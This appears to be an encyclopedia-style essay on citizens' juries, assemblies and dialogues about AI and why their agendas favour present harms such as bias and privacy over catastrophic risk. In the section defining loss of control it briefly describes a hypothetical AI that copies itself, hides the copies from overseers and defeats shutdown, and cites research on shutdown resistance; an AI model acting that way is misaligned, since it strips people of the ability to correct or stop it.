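# Catastrophic risk and present harms on the agenda of public deliberations about AI

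## Public deliberation on AI and the dispute over its agenda

Public deliberation on artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of bringing ordinary people together, often for several days, to learn about AI, discuss it and report what they think should happen. Governments, regulators, health services, research institutes and AI companies have all paid for such exercises. Participants have mostly discussed bias, privacy, jobs and whether anyone can explain a machine's decision to the person it affects. They have seldom discussed the possibility that humans lose control of AI systems or that AI causes human extinction. The reason is disputed, and much of the dispute is about who decides what participants discuss.

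### How a mini-public works

Most of these exercises are mini-publics or something similar. A mini-public is a group of ordinary people, usually drawn by lot to mirror a population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and report their conclusions. The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed a similar body in 1989 and called it a "minipopulus".

*Forms of Mini-Publics* (Escobar and Elstub, 2017) divides the process into five stages. Organisers first recruit members by drawing names at random from the electoral roll or a similar list, balancing the draw by characteristics such as age, gender, income and education so that the group resembles the population. Members then learn about the topic by reading briefing papers and questioning witnesses, who may be experts, officials or campaigners. A steering committee usually checks that the material is balanced. In the third stage, members discuss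 the topic in small groups. *Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Farrell, Curato and colleagues, 2019) suggests seven or eight people to a table, with a trained facilitator at each table to make sure everyone gets a turn. Members then decide by a show of hands, a secret ballot or a common statement that records where they agree and disagree. Finally, the organisers take the group's report to the people who might act on it.

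The forms differ in size and in what they produce. A citizens' jury has about 12 to 30 members, sits for a few days and ends in recommendations. A citizens' assembly also ends in recommendations, but it has 40 or more members and can last for months. The early assemblies that Escobar and Elstub describe, in two Canadian provinces, the Netherlands and Ireland, typically had 100 to 160 members. In a deliberative poll, members answer the same survey before and after discussion, and the result is the change in their opinions. Escobar and Elstub count this as a mini-public, while Farrell and colleagues hold that a mini-public should produce a recommendation as well as poll its members. A public dialogue is looser still. Lay people and experts meet in facilitated workshops to inform policy, and the workshops need not end in recommendations.

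These differences affect the agenda. Jurors can write a recommendation that nobody expected, but members of a deliberative poll cannot add a question to the survey, which the organisers write beforehand. In a dialogue without recommendations, a participant's worry reaches policymakers only if somebody writes it down.

Escobar and Elstub put the cost of a jury at £10,000 to £30,000 and that of a deliberative poll at about £200,000. Every exercise therefore has a commissioner, which pays for it or is meant to use its results, and a convenor, which designs and runs it. Together they set the remit, the question or task given to participants.

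### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Present harms are those that AI systems already cause or visibly threaten, such as bias, loss of privacy, job loss and deepfakes. For example, face-recognition software wrongly identified Kimberlee Williams, from Oklahoma, as a suspect in bank frauds in Maryland, and she spent six months in jail, according to the OECD's *Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Woman, Leading to Wrongful Six-Month Incarceration* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which took up the case, says that the police concealed their reliance on the software when they applied for an arrest warrant. It counts her as the fourteenth person in the United States wrongfully arrested after police relied on the technology.

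Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction, either because people misuse it or because of how the system itself behaves. Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Suppose a company lets an AI system run its computer network. The system copies itself to machines elsewhere, hides the copies from its overseers and defeats every attempt to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how likely such scenarios are and how bad they would be. Researchers can already test parts of the example. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to experiments on self-replication and resistance to shutdown, and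 to evidence that existing systems use limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios.

Many concerns don't fit neatly under either catastrophic risk or present harms. With weapons, for example, a drone whose software picks the wrong target does a present harm, whereas an AI system that helps someone design a pathogen could contribute to mass death. A jury that asks for "strict rules on AI in weapons" may have either in mind. Gradual concentration of power is also hard to classify. If a handful of companies or one government came to control the most capable systems, humans would still be in charge, but very few of them. Many people would call that a catastrophe if it became permanent, yet concerns about its early stages look like ordinary complaints about monopoly.

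The definition of loss of control is also unclear. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because competitors are doing so or because they trust the machine. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) observes that even a chatbot getting round one of its own guardrails is technically a mild case of loss of control. A participant who objects that banks and hospitals leave decisions to software that nobody can question is therefore making a point about accountability, and perhaps also one about passive loss of control. Any count of how often mini-publics discuss catastrophic risk depends on how the person counting classifies such remarks.

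### The "ethics" and "safety" communities

Two research communities, loosely labelled "ethics" and "safety", have formed around these concerns, and they have different origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that machines far more intelligent than people could end human life. Later researchers turned that worry into technical problems, such as how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot check. The field also drew on effective altruism, a movement that treats reducing extinction risk as a moral priority.

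AI ethics has its roots in applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of technology. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), it gained momentum when systems in everyday use began to produce visible, documented harms, and its main venues became the conferences on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT) and on AI, ethics and society (AIES). An AI safety researcher tends to attribute a system's failure to a badly specified objective, while an AI ethics researcher is more likely to attribute it to an institution that has automated an old injustice, and to ask whose objective it was.

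The AI safety and AI ethics communities have compatible concerns but compete mostly because they want the same scarce resources. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe a continuing struggle over attention, public awareness and funding. Roytburg and Miller set out each side's main complaint. Ethics researchers argue that a focus on unlikely but enormous disasters draws talent and money away from helping people whom AI is hurting now, many of them already marginalised. Safety researchers complain that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague for an engineer to act on. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records a further grievance among ethics researchers, that the safety side is better organised, recruits students more effectively and gets sympathisers into influential posts. Some on the safety side deny that this imbalance exists.

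The dispute predates the 2023 public statement on extinction risk from AI. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) described one camp that dismissed long-term worries as an overblown distraction, and some in the other camp who thought long-term problems were far more important than any near-term ones.

It is harder to say how deep the split goes. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-author links joined people within the same camp. But about half of the researchers with at least two papers in the collection had used keywords from both fields, which suggests that the division is less tidy than the co-authorship figure implies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify 3,555 papers by how they treated the other field. They found that 95.4% neither engaged with it nor combined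 its concerns with their own, and only 32 papers were openly confrontational. Open hostility is probably less likely to appear in research papers than elsewhere, so the count of 32 may understate it. The 95.4% figure is more useful here, because a convenor trained in one field could leave out the other field's concerns without any hostility, simply because they had never had to deal with them.

### Agenda power

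Leaving an issue off an agenda can be an exercise of power. The classic argument for this is Bachrach and Baratz's *Two Faces of Power* (1962), which mainly criticized Dahl, the political scientist who later proposed the minipopulus. Dahl had studied disputed decisions in New Haven to see whose preferences won. Different groups won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ruled the city.

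Bachrach and Baratz replied that the method captures only one face of power. People exercise power by winning open disputes, but also by upholding values and rules of procedure that keep some issues from ever becoming disputes. For example, Dahl had inferred that a citizens' commission in New Haven was virtually powerless because it had neither initiated nor vetoed any of the mayor's proposals. Bachrach and Baratz wrote that it was just as plausible that the commission was so powerful the mayor never proposed anything it would want to fight.

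A year later, Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, named the second face nondecision-making, the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's dominant values, myths, institutions and procedures. This differs from deciding to do nothing, as when a council debates a new school and votes against it, because in a nondecision the demand for a school never reaches the council. They took their example from an earlier study of a small American town, where school administrators kept quiet about real grievances because they knew what the town's leaders valued and that the town expected unanimous votes.

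Bachrach and Baratz granted that nobody can observe a nondecision, but answered that a researcher can still observe the grievance and the values and procedures that obstruct it. To show agenda power by this test, one would need to find somebody with a concern to raise and a rule, habit or expectation that stopped them. If a jury's report omits extinction, that does not show that anyone kept it out, since the jurors may have heard the case and found other matters more pressing. The test does not require bad faith. Although "manipulating" sounds deliberate, the 1962 article allows for dominant groups who are unaware of their dominance because nobody has ever seriously challenged it.

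### Four points at which an agenda is set

This kind of power can operate at four points in a mini-public. The earliest is commissioning, when somebody decides that an exercise will take place and on what subject. *Gatekeepers or Guardians?* (Saintraint, 2026) gives an example from Ireland, whose citizens' assemblies are among the best known. Abortion came onto the agenda there because an independent member of parliament made it a condition of supporting a minority government. A government can also decline to convene an assembly, and no other body has the means to start one.

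In *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies. Trade-offs and guiding principles*, Pfeffer (2024) counts the wording of the remit as part of framing and treats the choice of sub-themes as a further part of setting the agenda. The choice of witnesses is also part of framing. Pfeffer cites earlier studies in which elite control produced technical and economic framings of climate change that left out questions of justice. A remit can settle much of the agenda in advance. For example, *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes assemblies that would decide, on behalf of a wider population, whether companies may use people's data to train AI models. Members would spend their time on privacy and consent even if all of them were deeply worried about human extinction.

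Organisers have less control over the third point, participants' own contributions. The French president commissioned a national climate convention, but its members were largely free to develop their own ideas, and they proposed changing the constitution to make "ecocide" a crime. How much freedom members have depends on the design. Some juries and consensus conferences let members choose their witnesses, though often from a list that a committee has drawn up. An open agenda goes further and lets participants choose which issues to discuss or submit. But Pfeffer notes from earlier research that the more open the process, the vaguer the results tend to be and the less likely they are to change policy.

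The fourth point is the selection of recommendations, which happens twice. First, members vote and somebody drafts the report. Farrell and colleagues note that the secretariat sometimes writes the draft, and that members then need enough say over the text. The commissioner then chooses which recommendations to act on. Farrell and colleagues warn that a sponsor can take up the recommendations it likes and ignore the rest, and they advise deciding at the design stage how the sponsor must respond. A long list of recommendations makes it easier to be selective. In the British climate assembly, according to research that Pfeffer cites, the number of issues also led officials to doubt that members had had enough time for each.

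A topic can drop out at any of the four points, and the evidence that remains depends on which one. The minutes may show that members argued about loss of control and then voted down a recommendation on it, but if the remit never allowed for the subject, there may be no record that anyone wanted to discuss it.

Critics of public deliberation on AI have read this evidence in opposite ways. Some say that safety-minded organisers, whose first concern is catastrophic risk, exaggerate speculative dangers and neglect harms that people already suffer. Others say that ethics-minded organisers, whose first concern is present harms, keep catastrophic risk out of what participants hear and discuss. A third explanation is that the agenda follows from the work of the body that commissions the deliberation, so a health service asks about patients and a data regulator asks about data, whatever the organisers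 believe.

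## What the exercises of 2016 to 2022 discussed

None of the main public deliberations on AI held before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 asked participants about catastrophic risk. Jurors in at least one of them raised it anyway, but they included nothing about it in their final conditions.

Six exercises show the range of what organisers tried. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, commissioned a dialogue on machine learning, in which computers learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017) reported the findings. The Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce (RSA), a separate London charity, held a citizens' jury on automated decisions, which its report *Democratising decisions about technology* describes in detail. In Canada, the Université de Montréal organised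 workshops that led to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence. Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022), in *Researching Public Trust in Datafication*, described a small jury they had run. Peppin (2021), in *The Citizens’ Biometrics Council*, reported on a council that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI research institute, had set up to discuss technologies such as face recognition. Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues held a deliberative poll on AI in public services, and CDDRL, the Stanford University centre that houses Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab, published a summary.

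| Exercise | Participants and date | Commissioner and convenor | Remit | Main issues | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Society dialogue | Workshops and a survey, 2016 | Royal Society commissioned it; Ipsos MORI ran it | Awareness of machine learning and attitudes to its uses | Accidents, replacement of workers, over-reliance, impersonal services, narrowed choices | Outside the remit and the four themes of concern |
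| RSA jury | 25 to 29 jurors, four days, May to October 2018 | DeepMind commissioned and funded it; the RSA ran it | When, if ever, automated decision systems are appropriate | Bias, explanation, accountability, jobs, misuse of data | Outside the remit; briefing put human-level AI decades away, if ever; jurors asked about it; absent from their conditions |
| Montreal Declaration workshops | More than 500 people, 2018 | Université de Montréal | Ethical principles for AI | Privacy, autonomy, fairness, responsibility, democracy | Principles cover dangerous misuse and decisions to kill; none is devoted to extinction or loss of control |
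| Jury of Kennedy and colleagues | 12 jurors, one day, summer 2019 | A research council funded it; the researchers ran it | Criteria for ethical, just and trusted data-driven systems | Transparency, control of personal data, security, regulation | Outside the remit and not named in the briefing; some jurors uneasy about future systems; "human fail-safes" in the final list |
| Citizens' Biometrics Council | 50 members, February to October 2020 | Ada Lovelace Institute, with the dialogue specialists Hopkins Van Mil | What is or isn't acceptable in the use of biometrics | Surveillance, regulation, oversight, standards | Outside the remit and the three main recommendations |
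| Public-sector deliberative poll | A deliberating group and a control group | University researchers | AI in refugee placement, welfare-to-work and parole | Support for AI in each kind of decision | Outside the three cases |

### Narrow questions and short horizons

The deliberative poll had the narrowest scope. Participants considered three kinds of decisions that officials make about individuals: where to settle a refugee, how to help someone move from benefits into work, and whether to release a prisoner on parole. According to CDDRL, participants became more supportive of using AI in these decisions once they knew more about the cases. This is fairly good evidence because the researchers compared participants with a control group, and a news story that changed everyone's mind about AI would have changed the control group's views too. But the poll did not measure concern about catastrophic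 risk, since answers about these decisions gave participants no way to express a fear of extinction.

The Citizens' Biometrics Council had more freedom, since its members wrote recommendations, but it considered only one family of technologies. Biometric systems use data about faces, fingerprints, voices or ways of walking, often to identify people. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* gives the council's question as "What is or isn't OK when it comes to the use of biometrics?" According to Interface, experts briefed the members on how organisations use the technologies, the ethical questions and the state of regulation. These experts came from government, policing, industry and campaign groups, according to Research Live's *Stronger regulation required for biometrics*. The council's main recommendations were for stronger regulation, a single independent oversight body and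 clearer standards for developing and deploying the technologies.

One member of that council thought using biometrics to withdraw money from a bank was uncontroversial, but saw "another range of issues" when police use them to identify people in the street. Concern about police surveillance can develop into concern about permanent concentration of power, but the council's question did not direct discussion towards that, and it was even further from the subject of machines escaping human control.

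The Royal Society's dialogue covered a wider subject, but it belonged to a programme that looked at the potential of machine learning over only the next five to ten years, according to *People and machines*, a conference abstract about the dialogue. Participants wanted to know why people use the technology and who gains and loses by it. Most knew little about it at the start, since only 9% of the people in the accompanying survey recognised the term "machine learning".

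According to DataEthics.eu, a think tank based in Denmark, participants in the dialogue worried that machines would harm people, replace them, make services impersonal and restrict their experience of life, for example through targeted advertising. The concern about replacement covered both losing jobs to machines and relying too much on them. Participants hoped machines could help with problems as large as climate change, but DataEthics.eu's example of harm is an accident with a self-driving car. The Royal Society responded by recommending continued contact between researchers and the public, and ethics training for postgraduate students of machine learning.

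The Montreal workshops are the best test of whether narrow remits explain the omission, because their remit was broad: participants were helping to draw up general principles for the whole field. Many of them worked from short fictional scenarios in health care, education, work, policing and city life. The resulting declaration has ten principles, and parts of it come close to addressing catastrophic risk. Under the principle of prudence, access to an algorithm should be restricted when its misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety. Under the principle of responsibility, only human beings should make any decision to kill. Yet none of the ten is devoted to extinction or to systems that people can no longer correct. The scenarios may be part of the reason, because they were set in 2025, only seven years ahead, and most people in 2018 would have expected AI by then to be a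 better version of what they already had.

A broad remit was not enough to bring catastrophic risk into the results. The Royal Society and the Montreal organisers also chose to look no more than ten years ahead, which suited their aim of informing decisions soon. Anyone who thought dangerous AI was decades away would have considered it outside that period.

The organisers of narrower exercises also had good reasons for their choices. The RSA acknowledged that experts were debating safety and malicious use as well as data rights and accountability. It and its advisers chose automated decision systems, which are computer systems that make or inform a decision about a person or business. They did so mainly because companies and public bodies were already using these systems widely. The RSA also preferred a question that would produce practical conditions to a general discussion of AI ethics.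 There were many present harms to discuss. For example, South Wales Police's face-recognition system had wrongly flagged more than 2,400 people in 15 deployments, and 91% of its matches were mistaken.

### What became of the RSA jurors' questions

The RSA's jury is the clearest example of a discussion in which catastrophic risk came up and was then dropped. Its jurors came from England and Wales and heard 24 expert witnesses over the four days. They examined cases from recruitment, health care and criminal justice. DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, paid for the jury but, according to the RSA, played no part in designing or running it.

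A policy adviser from the Royal Society explained the basic terms. She presented machine learning as "narrow" AI, which does one kind of task well. According to the briefing, experts thought machines with the full range of human abilities were at least decades away and might never be possible.

The RSA printed thirteen technical questions that jurors asked about AI. On a generous reading, six concern control, malice or the prospect of more general intelligence. One juror asked whether AI would remain narrow. Another asked how far people would take machine learning and whether it would be "Terminator-style", a reference to the films in which machines try to exterminate humanity. Jurors also asked what would happen if a system learned in a way nobody intended, whether people could stop it learning at some point to keep control, and how to prevent AI from becoming malicious or being used maliciously.

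AI safety researchers work on versions of the same questions. The RSA's staff treated them partly as difficulties of understanding. They wrote that some jurors, particularly older ones, struggled with the idea of machines that learn for themselves, because they found it hard to imagine how people would keep control of such machines. The staff then listed key areas of "concern and control", but the control in that list is more modest, covering a system's training data, accountability for it, testing before use and protection from hackers.

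In one session, jurors experimented with a drawing program, the voice assistant Siri and a Harry Potter chapter generated by a predictive-text keyboard. RSA staff noticed that this eased some jurors' fear of general AI by showing them how hard it was to perfect even one narrow application. That reassurance depended on how poorly the technology worked in 2018.

The jury's main conditions for using automated decision systems were unbiased training data, limits on data collection, anonymity, clear legal duties to test and monitor, independent audits, and a right to an explanation and an appeal. A longer list adds back-up systems in case of malfunction and a trained person who can weigh the machine's prediction against other factors. Neither list mentions extinction or loss of control. The juror's question about general intelligence is reflected in the body of the document, where jurors recommend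 that other citizens ask whether the "expertise of AI" will become more varied in future. The shorter list of questions in the executive summary omits this question.

The RSA handled job losses, a present harm, in much the same way as loss of control, which suggests that it was not singling out speculative fears. Jurors were anxious about jobs throughout, and some needed constant reassurance that the systems would support workers and not replace them. Facilitators brought the conversation back by reminding jurors of the question they had to answer, which hung on the wall at every session. The RSA advises future organisers to consider confining the subject to an early session of its own. Jobs fared somewhat better than loss of control because the longer list of conditions includes a call for policies to protect people from unemployment, though the summary omits that condition too.

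On jobs, the RSA's account meets Bachrach and Baratz's test for agenda power, since jurors had a concern and the question on the wall obstructed discussion of it. The evidence is weaker on loss of control, because jurors did ask their questions and the answers may have satisfied them. The RSA believed the process "seemed to assuage some of the more alarmist concerns" while bringing out more nuanced ones about transparency and explanation. It also printed the "Terminator" question in its executive summary, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to hide the subject. Most likely, the organisers thought the fear was mistaken, told jurors why, and moved on to the question on the wall.

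### How one risk in a briefing reached the final list

Experts can also add to an agenda, as happened in the jury run by Kennedy and colleagues. The researchers wanted to know what would make people trust systems that rely on personal data. Because money was short, two of them were the only expert witnesses and the third facilitated. They are unusually frank about how this affected the result.

Jurors began by discussing personalised services, voice assistants, face recognition and data scoring, in which a computer rates people using information about them. Some were comfortable with the technology as it stood but nervous about how it might develop. One juror found data scoring trustworthy for the moment, but said that "in the future it scares me what it could become". The jurors then drew up eleven criteria for trusting such systems, most of them about transparency, control over one's own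 data, and regulation.

Helen Kennedy then gave a talk on five benefits and five risks. The first four risks were problems of ownership and control, loss of privacy, error, and bias. The fifth was "technological dependency", the tendency to defer to a system because it seems objective and scientific. Most of the question time went on this risk. Afterwards the jurors added six criteria, and Kennedy and colleagues trace four of them directly to technological dependency. One of these four was that a system should always have human oversight.

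None of the new criteria made the top five when the researchers combined the jurors' individual rankings from that morning. But when the jurors had to agree on a final list of five at the end of the day, they included the demand that "despite further developments there are always human fail-safes".

Technological dependency and passive loss of control can both begin with people trusting the machine, so this jury came closer to catastrophic risk than its remit would suggest. How close depends on what the jurors meant. By "fail-safe" they may have meant something like a bank clerk with the authority to overrule a credit score, and most of the day's examples were on that scale. But the phrase "further developments" suggests that they were also thinking about future systems, which would fit the nervousness they had expressed that morning.

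Kennedy and colleagues conclude that the choice of the fifth risk shaped the discussion and eventually the criteria. A single jury without a comparison group cannot prove this, since the jurors might have reached the same criteria unaided, but the lists from before and after the talk make it likely. If one item on a witness's slide can have this effect, then items missing from the slides matter as well. The same twelve jurors might have made a recommendation about AI systems that resist correction if a witness had listed those as the fifth risk.

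The facilitator, Robin Steedman, turned jurors' remarks into short written criteria, often after somebody had made a long statement or thought aloud. She tried not to add any interpretation, but she and her colleagues accept that she also helped to shape the list.

### What "oversight" means in the wider research

Machado, Silva and Neiva (2023), in *Publics' views on ethical challenges of artificial intelligence*, reviewed 64 studies of what various groups think about the ethics of AI. The most common theme was "human agency and oversight", which appeared in 55 of the studies, followed by privacy and data governance, which appeared in 43. The other five themes, which include fairness, safety and transparency, each appeared in 31 to 39.

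Most of the studies behind these figures used surveys or interviews, so the figures are not a count of what mini-publics discussed. Many of the studies concerned health care or public services. Participants were often members of the general public, but also included health professionals, students, managers and AI developers. A study could count towards several themes.

The themes came from the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out seven requirements for AI systems. Machado and colleagues sorted quotations from each study under those seven headings, none of which is catastrophic risk. If people in a study had talked about extinction, their comments would have had to go under safety, societal well-being or another heading, and the totals would not have shown that extinction came up.

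The reviewers used the heading "human agency and oversight" for concerns that machines would replace people or erode their skills, that people would stop thinking critically, and that they would come to depend on technology they could not judge. The heading also covers demands that the person affected should have the last say and that a human should confirm or correct what a system recommends. It is broad, and even includes views on which African experts and communities researchers should consult about a health project.

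Oversight in this sense means that people supervise a tool that operates as instructed. Suppose a hospital uses software to find tumours on scans. Patients want a doctor to check each result, to be able to reject it, and to explain the decision in person. The hospital can fail them by giving the doctor too little time or by punishing doctors who reject the software's results. In either case, the hospital could fix the problem by changing its rules, and it could switch the software off.

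In a loss of control, people can no longer switch the AI off, and a doctor's right to reject its diagnosis does not protect against that. Concerns about human oversight and loss of control overlap in the worry about over-dependence, but someone who wants a doctor to look at a scan is not necessarily expressing a fear of losing control of AI.

One quotation in the review, from a survey of Danish adults about AI in health care, lists "loss of control to machines" among possible consequences that also include unemployment, mass surveillance and longer lives. Machado and colleagues filed the quotation under societal and environmental well-being, which is not the heading that the figure of 55 refers to. They acknowledge that they did not analyse the topics within each theme in depth. The figure therefore cannot show how many studies touched on loss of control.

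The reviewers also recorded why researchers had consulted people. Of the studies, 33 aimed to improve innovation by drawing on what the public knows, 29 aimed to build trust in AI or acceptance of it, and only 11 aimed to give citizens more say. A researcher who wants patients to accept a diagnostic tool will ask them about that tool. These aims therefore lend some support to the idea that an exercise's practical purpose sets its agenda. However, research agencies, which have no product to sell, funded 47 of the 64 studies.

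### What silence in a report can prove

Organisers usually write the published report, which is the last in a series of records. After each session of the RSA's jury, RSA staff summarised the discussion. They read the summary back to the jurors at the start of the next session, made any changes the jurors wanted, and based the final document on the agreed text. This is a reasonable safeguard against misquotation but a weaker one against omissions, because people find it easier to correct a sentence in front of them than to notice that one is missing, especially after a gap as long as the four months before the RSA's last session. The RSA suggests that other organisers could let jurors keep their own records.

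Kennedy and colleagues kept fuller records than most. They recorded and transcribed the whole day, and at set moments they asked jurors to write their feelings on sticky notes. After the first discussion, one juror wrote of feeling comfortable for now "but a little nervous for the future". No criterion on the first list reflects that unease, so readers would have seen almost no sign of it if the researchers had published only the criteria.

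Published remarks can also make a concern seem more widespread than it was. The RSA's "Terminator" question came from one juror out of more than two dozen, and organisers tend to remember vivid phrases. The question shows that the subject came up, but not whether the other jurors shared the fear or whether the juror who asked was still worried by October.

The same caution applies to reviews that combine the findings of many exercises. *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023) reviewed British and some foreign evidence for the Ada Lovelace Institute just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Its sources included nine deliberative processes and 14 representative surveys. It found consistent concern about machines making decisions that change people's lives, about privacy and about the loss of human judgement, along with strong demand for independent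 regulation. The agreement across so many different methods is good evidence that people hold these concerns.

Field Reid and colleagues also suggest that the evidence can reveal where policymakers' attention, for example to national security, does not match the public's main concerns. The evidence is much weaker on that point because, as they note, the studies they reviewed did not necessarily ask about "safety". People who spend a weekend discussing face recognition or hospital data can show how much they care about those subjects, but not whether they care more about them than about loss of control, unless they are asked to consider both.

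## What changed after ChatGPT and the 2023 extinction statement

Between November 2022 and November 2023, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction went from a topic of specialist debate to one discussed by newspapers and heads of government. Public deliberations on AI changed much less. Organisers took up newer systems and harms, but mostly kept asking how hospitals, police forces and employers should use AI.

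### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write passable text on almost any subject, on 30 November 2022. It changed the experience of AI that people would bring to a deliberation. Few people in the Royal Society's survey six years earlier had recognised the term "machine learning". In 2018, some of the RSA's jurors were reassured by how clumsy AI programs were, but those programs would hardly have reassured jurors who had used ChatGPT.

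In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They raised present harms as well as catastrophic risk, asking whether machines should flood the news with propaganda and take over jobs, and whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. They added that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions, which is an argument for public deliberation whether or not they had citizens' assemblies in mind.

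The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a much narrower statement in May. In one sentence, its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who had done most to develop the underlying methods.

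The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, among them the United States and China, signed a declaration stating that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. The declaration also covered bias, privacy and fairness. The guests came mainly from governments, companies and research institutions, although a small People's Panel on AI followed the events around the summit.

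In June, Fortune (2023) published a proposal to give the public a larger role through a global citizens' assembly on AI, with local assemblies running alongside it. The suggested model was the European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe, which combined four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens with a website that had 5 million visitors.

### "High risk" at the US Public Assembly

The US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence met in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement and shortly before the Bletchley summit. Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran it with the Center for New Democratic Processes, a non-profit that organises citizens' juries. Brookings, a think tank that hosted the launch of the results, called it the first national deliberative event on AI in the United States.

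Zhang (2024) gives the organisers' account in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*. Her team selected 40 adults at random. They came from 21 states, ranged from college students to retirees, and met by videoconference over eight days. The organisers paid them, according to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub at George Washington University. Eight computer scientists and AI ethicists explained how AI works, how governments regulate it, and what happens in four kinds of system: those that use administrative data, health records, images of faces, or browsing and search histories.

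Members saw benefits and risks in each. They liked the idea of AI helping with diagnosis, for instance, but worried about mistakes and discrimination against marginalised groups. More wanted to hold developers and the organisations using a system accountable for harm than wanted to hold individual users accountable. A majority wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who was responsible in each case. They also agreed that a system which violates people's rights does serious harm even when it is "technically correct", such as face-recognition software that correctly identifies everyone at a peaceful protest.

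The assembly's title uses the term "high risk", which in regulation means something different from the risk in the extinction statement. Under the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft when the assembly met, a system is high-risk mainly because of what people use it for. The listed uses include choosing job applicants, scoring borrowers, deciding who gets public benefits and identifying people by their faces. A company that supplies such a system has to check its data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The main concern is serious harm to the person the system makes a decision about.

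A credit-scoring program is therefore high-risk in this sense even though no fault in it could kill millions of people. Being able to help someone design a pathogen does not make a general-purpose model high-risk. The Act covers such models under a separate category, "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its preamble mentions problems of control among these risks. The two categories can overlap, since a system that helps run a power grid can be high-risk and its failure could kill many people. But the assembly's four cases came from the part of the high-risk list furthest from catastrophe.

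Zhang later listed discrimination, malicious use and threats to physical safety as reasons for further regulation. The last two could include mass death, but people who had spent eight days on health records and search histories had little reason to consider it. Timing may be part of the explanation, as the organisers had probably chosen their cases before the extinction statement appeared. Research teams usually have to plan and fund an assembly long before it meets.

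### Remits after Bletchley

Such a delay cannot explain the remits of 2024 and 2025. In October 2025, almost three years after the release of ChatGPT, Stanford University researchers held a national deliberative poll about a Colorado law that uses "high risk" much as the European Union does. The version passed in 2024 applies to AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about matters such as a person's job, home, loan or medical care.

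According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed AI in work, health care and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of companies that develop or use these systems. The law concerns algorithms that make predictions and decisions, not generative AI. A poll designed around the law could therefore measure opinion on rejected job applications with some precision, but it had no obvious place for questions about the dangers named in the 2023 statement.

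The Stanford team made this choice because Congress had passed no general law on AI, while most states had introduced bills, and because lawmakers can do more with opinions on a specific proposal than with opinions on AI as a whole. As a result, the legislators who wrote a law also set the agenda for a deliberation about it.

In Britain, an election programme had a similar effect. In September 2024 ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, commissioned a public dialogue with the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public. *AI and the Missions for Government* (Harris, Kinsella and Mendez-Sayer, 2024) describes the two day-long workshops, one in Liverpool with 21 people and one in Cambridge with 19. The organisers chose the four of the new Labour government's "missions" that most directly involved public services: health, education, crime and policing, and energy. At each table,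 participants received a list of issues drawn from the Labour manifesto and policy papers. They could add to the list, and each then chose one or two issues to discuss in relation to AI.

The organisers also asked everyone at the start for one hope and one concern about AI in general. Many people spontaneously mentioned job losses. Harris and colleagues write that the focus on public services, with its questions about workloads and staff shortages, then "shifted discussions away" from that concern. It remained only in the demand that AI should help staff and not replace them. Six years earlier, the RSA's facilitators had moved jurors off the same subject by pointing to the question on the wall, but in Cambridge and Liverpool the list of issues was enough to do this.

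The Royal Academy of Engineering, which supports engineers and advises the British government, held People's AI Stewardship Summits in Belfast, Glasgow, Liverpool, Swansea and finally London. These were closer to public dialogues than to juries, since members of the public sat with entrepreneurs, policymakers, academics and campaigners. The London summit in July 2025 dealt with health and transport because both mattered to the city, according to the Academy's *People's AI Stewardship Summit* (2025). The Academy also funds and mentors engineering entrepreneurs, and one speaker welcomed the summits as a chance for "our founders" to meet the people who would use their technology.

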